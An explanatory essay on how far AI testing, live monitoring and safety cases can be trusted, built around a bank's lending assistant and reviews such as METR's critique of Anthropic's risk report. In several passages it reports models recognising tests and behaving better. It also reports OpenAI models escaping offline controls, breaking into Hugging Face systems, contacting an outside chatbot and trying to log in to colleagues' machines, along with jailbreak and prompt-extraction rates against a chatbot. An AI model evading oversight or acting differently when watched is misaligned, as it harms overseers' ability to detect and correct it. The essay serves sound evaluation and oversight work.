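The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 trials can't distinguish a very good system from a fairly good one. A system that fails in 0.1 percent of uses would pass such a test about 74 percent of the time. A single failure in the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 percent. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is why the bank's test set is that size.

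The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers ask ten questions about each of 30 customer files, and a leak depends mainly on the file, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 300. The upper bound would then be about 10 percent.

Tests can also miss faults that occur only in rare cases. Suppose 5 percent of applications are joint applications from couples, and the permission rule fails in a tenth of those because it treats the couple's two files as one account. The overall failure rate is then 0.5 percent. A test set without joint applications would never reveal the fault, and a test of 300 randomly chosen applications would miss it 22 percent of the time. A test of just 30 joint applications would miss it only 4 percent of the time, so testers who know where a system is likely to fail should test those cases separately.

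The choice of test cases can change whether a system passes, as with clean and photographed payslips. In Paul and Nandy's study, a marketing generator's safety filter blocked 99.2 percent of overtly harmful text but let through 34 percent of 150 claims designed to be technically true yet deceptive.

A bound based on ordinary use also doesn't apply to attackers. Paul and Nandy tried 200 known attacks on the advisory chatbot, which had never been tested this way. They got it to reveal its hidden instructions in 23 percent of attempts and to give prohibited advice in 8 percent. Someone who adapted the attacks to the chatbot would presumably do at least as well.

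After a vendor's update, the bank also has 30,000 clean trials of a product it no longer runs.

Finally, a language model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. More trials don't help, because they too measure only its behavior in tests. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that this "evaluation awareness" might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

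This problem affects the bank's data claim less than most others, because ordinary software enforces the permission rule regardless of what the model recognizes. The problem matters much more for claims about the model's conduct, such as the claim that it won't look for a way around the rule.

### Whether tests before release predict failures in use

Companies rarely publish a test result together with the failure rate they later see in use, so there is little direct evidence on how well test results predict failures. The evidence available from 2026 suggests that an accurate test result can become wrong soon after the test.

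The best example is the advisory chatbot, which answered 12,000 questions a day by searching a collection of 84,000 documents. Over six weeks, its operators rebuilt the collection three times. On a fixed set of 500 questions, the share of answers with made-up content rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percent, although nobody had changed the language model. If users' questions resembled those 500, the chatbot would have given about 470 more such answers a day.

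The increase of 3.9 points is probably real, since its margin of error is about 2.7 points either way. (The second figure may be an average of several runs, because 7.1 percent of 500 is 35.5 answers.) Paul and Nandy point out that the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and that rebuilding a document collection doesn't clearly count as one. The operators could therefore have kept a valid assessment on file while the error rate doubled.

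Although the results from the 500 questions became outdated as a forecast, asking the same questions again worked well for detecting problems. This supports using quick, repeatable tests. The full set of automated checks added about 45 minutes to each release of the chatbot.

Developers can also make tests more realistic by using records of real work. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety procedures, reports that the company replays records from its internal coding assistant to see how a new model would behave. Staff then use the model in their own work before its public release. Replays use tasks that people actually set, and a model is less likely to recognize a replay as a test.

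OpenAI reports that it found misaligned actions when its staff used models that carry out long tasks, and that it then paused deployment and rebuilt its monitoring. Earlier tests had either missed these actions or not been designed to detect them. The bank could also start with limited staff use, giving the assistant to 20 officers for a month before giving it to 200, with specialists redoing a sample of the decisions.

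### Monitoring deployed systems

Whether a sample of live output is large enough depends on how common the failure is, and the number of answers reviewed matters more than the percentage. The chatbot's operators reviewed 50 answers a day, or 0.4 percent. That was probably enough to reveal the rise in the error rate within a week or two, provided the reviewers chose answers at random, recognized the bad ones and kept count. In a week's 350 answers, they would expect about 11 bad ones at the original error rate and about 25 at the later one, a difference chance would seldom produce. Paul and Nandy's check nevertheless flagged the sample as far too small to detect a 5 percent change in quality with 95 percent confidence.

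Sampling hardly works for rare failures. If the lending assistant leaks data once in 10,000 drafts and the bank reviews 50 of each day's 500, reviewers will see a leak about once every ten months. The bank's alarm therefore has to check every letter automatically.

A company can also watch for changes that tend to cause failures. Paul and Nandy's system looks for five:

- a shift in the system's output over 24 hours;
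- changes to the documents it searches;
- edits to its standing instructions;
- changes to small trained components added to the model;
- new abilities.

Minor changes trigger automatic tests within four hours, more serious changes trigger a manual review within 48 hours, and a newly discovered ability triggers a full reassessment. This can catch a problem before it harms many customers, but it can't catch a change the vendor doesn't announce unless the output shifts noticeably.

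An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some idea of how quickly monitoring can work. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used an internal software service to reach the internet and to pass messages between agents that should have been isolated. According to 日本時事新聞, the service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

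On September 20, a research model found a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. This time monitoring detected the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours later. Two incidents aren't enough to establish a trend, and the second was much less serious, but in September stopping the job took much longer than detecting the behavior.

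OpenAI now has a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that excludes the time people spend deciding to give the order. OpenAI avoids some of this delay by automatically stopping a job when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The lending assistant would produce about 156 drafts in two and a half hours of an eight-hour day. The bank's ten-minute limit should therefore run from the alarm rather than from the decision to switch off.

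A monitor redesigned because of past failures should do better on those failures than on new ones, so testing it on them can overstate how well it works. OpenAI redesigned its monitoring after its model misbehaved, then replayed a small set of those situations with the new monitoring in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. That judgment is debatable, because in one missed case the model tried without success to log in to other employees' machines for no good reason.

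### How a safety case links claims and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a main claim, such as "the lending assistant is acceptably safe for drafting mortgage decisions at this bank", and divides it into smaller claims that people can check. One part might look like this:

- Claim: the assistant exposes another customer's data in at most 1 of 10,000 sessions.
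- Evidence: 30,000 test sessions without a leak.
- Argument: the invented customers resemble real ones, the live system has the same version and permissions as the tested one, and the alarm would reveal it if either assumption stopped being true.

The argument is easy to leave out because a claim followed by a lot of evidence looks complete without it. Writing the argument down exposes irrelevant evidence, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate filed under a claim about error rates.

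A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise that misses serious hazards. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably come into contact with a very hot air duct. The Nimrod had a safety case that was supposed to find this kind of hazard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had produced it in the preceding years, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

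Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a documentation exercise. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open, and QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly.

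Thirty years of flying was real evidence, but like a series of trials without a failure, it could show only that such a fire was rare. Examining the design was meant to find what the flight record couldn't show. People who already believe a design is safe will probably search less thoroughly, and a team that wants to launch an AI product is in much the same position.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them short, proportionate and easy to understand, with the operator's own staff doing more of the work. One disaster also can't show how often safety cases fail.

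OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behavior as they become more capable.

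In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to public release. The reviews cover the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the model.

OpenAI has shown that it can pause work on its models, but not that a weak safety case would stop a model when nothing has gone wrong yet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company announced a two-week pause of some training in August, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. These pauses followed incidents and a worrying capability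 result, and both came before the November procedures.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report is one of the most detailed public examples of this kind of argument. Its section on misalignment is more than 65 pages long and contains eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that known misalignment would cause little harm.

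The third claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere and that Anthropic hasn't discovered. Four smaller claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, these models' training, and tests of these models. Two of the smaller claims are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two are that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

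Several moderately strong arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't fail together. Suppose each of four checks would miss a severely misaligned model half the time. All four would miss it about 6 percent of the time if they failed independently, but half the time if they all failed for the same reason, such as the model recognizing that it is being tested.

On October 20, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher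 risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone can accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it, but their reason for accepting it still matters. An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited no longer applies when a more capable model replaces it. Similarly, the bank might argue that its assistant is safe because it can only write drafts. That may be true, but the argument would no longer apply if the bank let the assistant send letters by itself, even if the model stayed the same.

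METR reached similar verdicts on Anthropic's treatment of a different risk, that AI could automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low but found the evidence in an earlier report inadequate to establish it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company is supposed to change course when a model crosses such a threshold, so uncertainty about whether one has is a practical problem even when the present danger is small.

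Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to concentrate on verifying safety cases. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators. This objection applies much less to the bank, whose claims are about leaks and misread payslips, which people can count.

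### Access, independence and power to stop deployment

Internal testers, outside testers and insurers differ in what they can see, whom they depend on and what happens if they object.

| Who checks | Access | Independence | Power to stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testers | Usually the best, including code, logs and colleagues | Weak, since they work for the company that wants to launch | Complete, if the company grants it and honors it |
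| Outside testers | Whatever the company or the law allows | Stronger, depending on who pays and who controls publication | Usually none, apart from publicity |
| Insurers | Mostly questionnaires and outside scans, sometimes test results | Their own money is at risk, but they also want to sell policies | They can refuse cover or charge more |

Internal reviewers can often only advise. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The bank's head of data protection has more power, because the assistant can't go live unless she agrees or the chief executive overrules her in writing.

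Kim and colleagues note that outside testers may lack important data, and METR's work shows how much the terms of outside testing can vary. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning.

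Anthropic has since given outside evaluators more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that it can't veto publication of their risk analysis. It can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to trust its judgment of evidence they can't see.

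Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which could disqualify a financial auditor. Gyges is right that METR can't stop a release. But METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. That criticism could help a regulator or board with the power to stop a release.

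Insurers can charge a company more for weak evidence without any legal authority. In 2025, Armilla, a company that arranges AI insurance through Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy that pays out if an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. To price such a policy, the insurer needs a measured starting point and an estimate of how fast performance declines, so the customer has to produce test results. However, an insurer cares only about losses that the policy covers. If the policy covers leaks but not wrongful refusals, the insurer has no financial reason to ask about misread payslips.

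The cost of testing also limits what insurers will check. Suppose a policy pays $2 million after a serious leak, which has a 1 percent chance each year. A thorough test that halved that chance would save $10,000 a year on average, so the insurer wouldn't pay $50,000 to test one bank's assistant and would probably send a questionnaire instead. If 100 insured lenders used the same product, the same test could save $1 million a year. The insurer would have even more reason to pay for it because a single flaw could lead to claims from all 100 at once.
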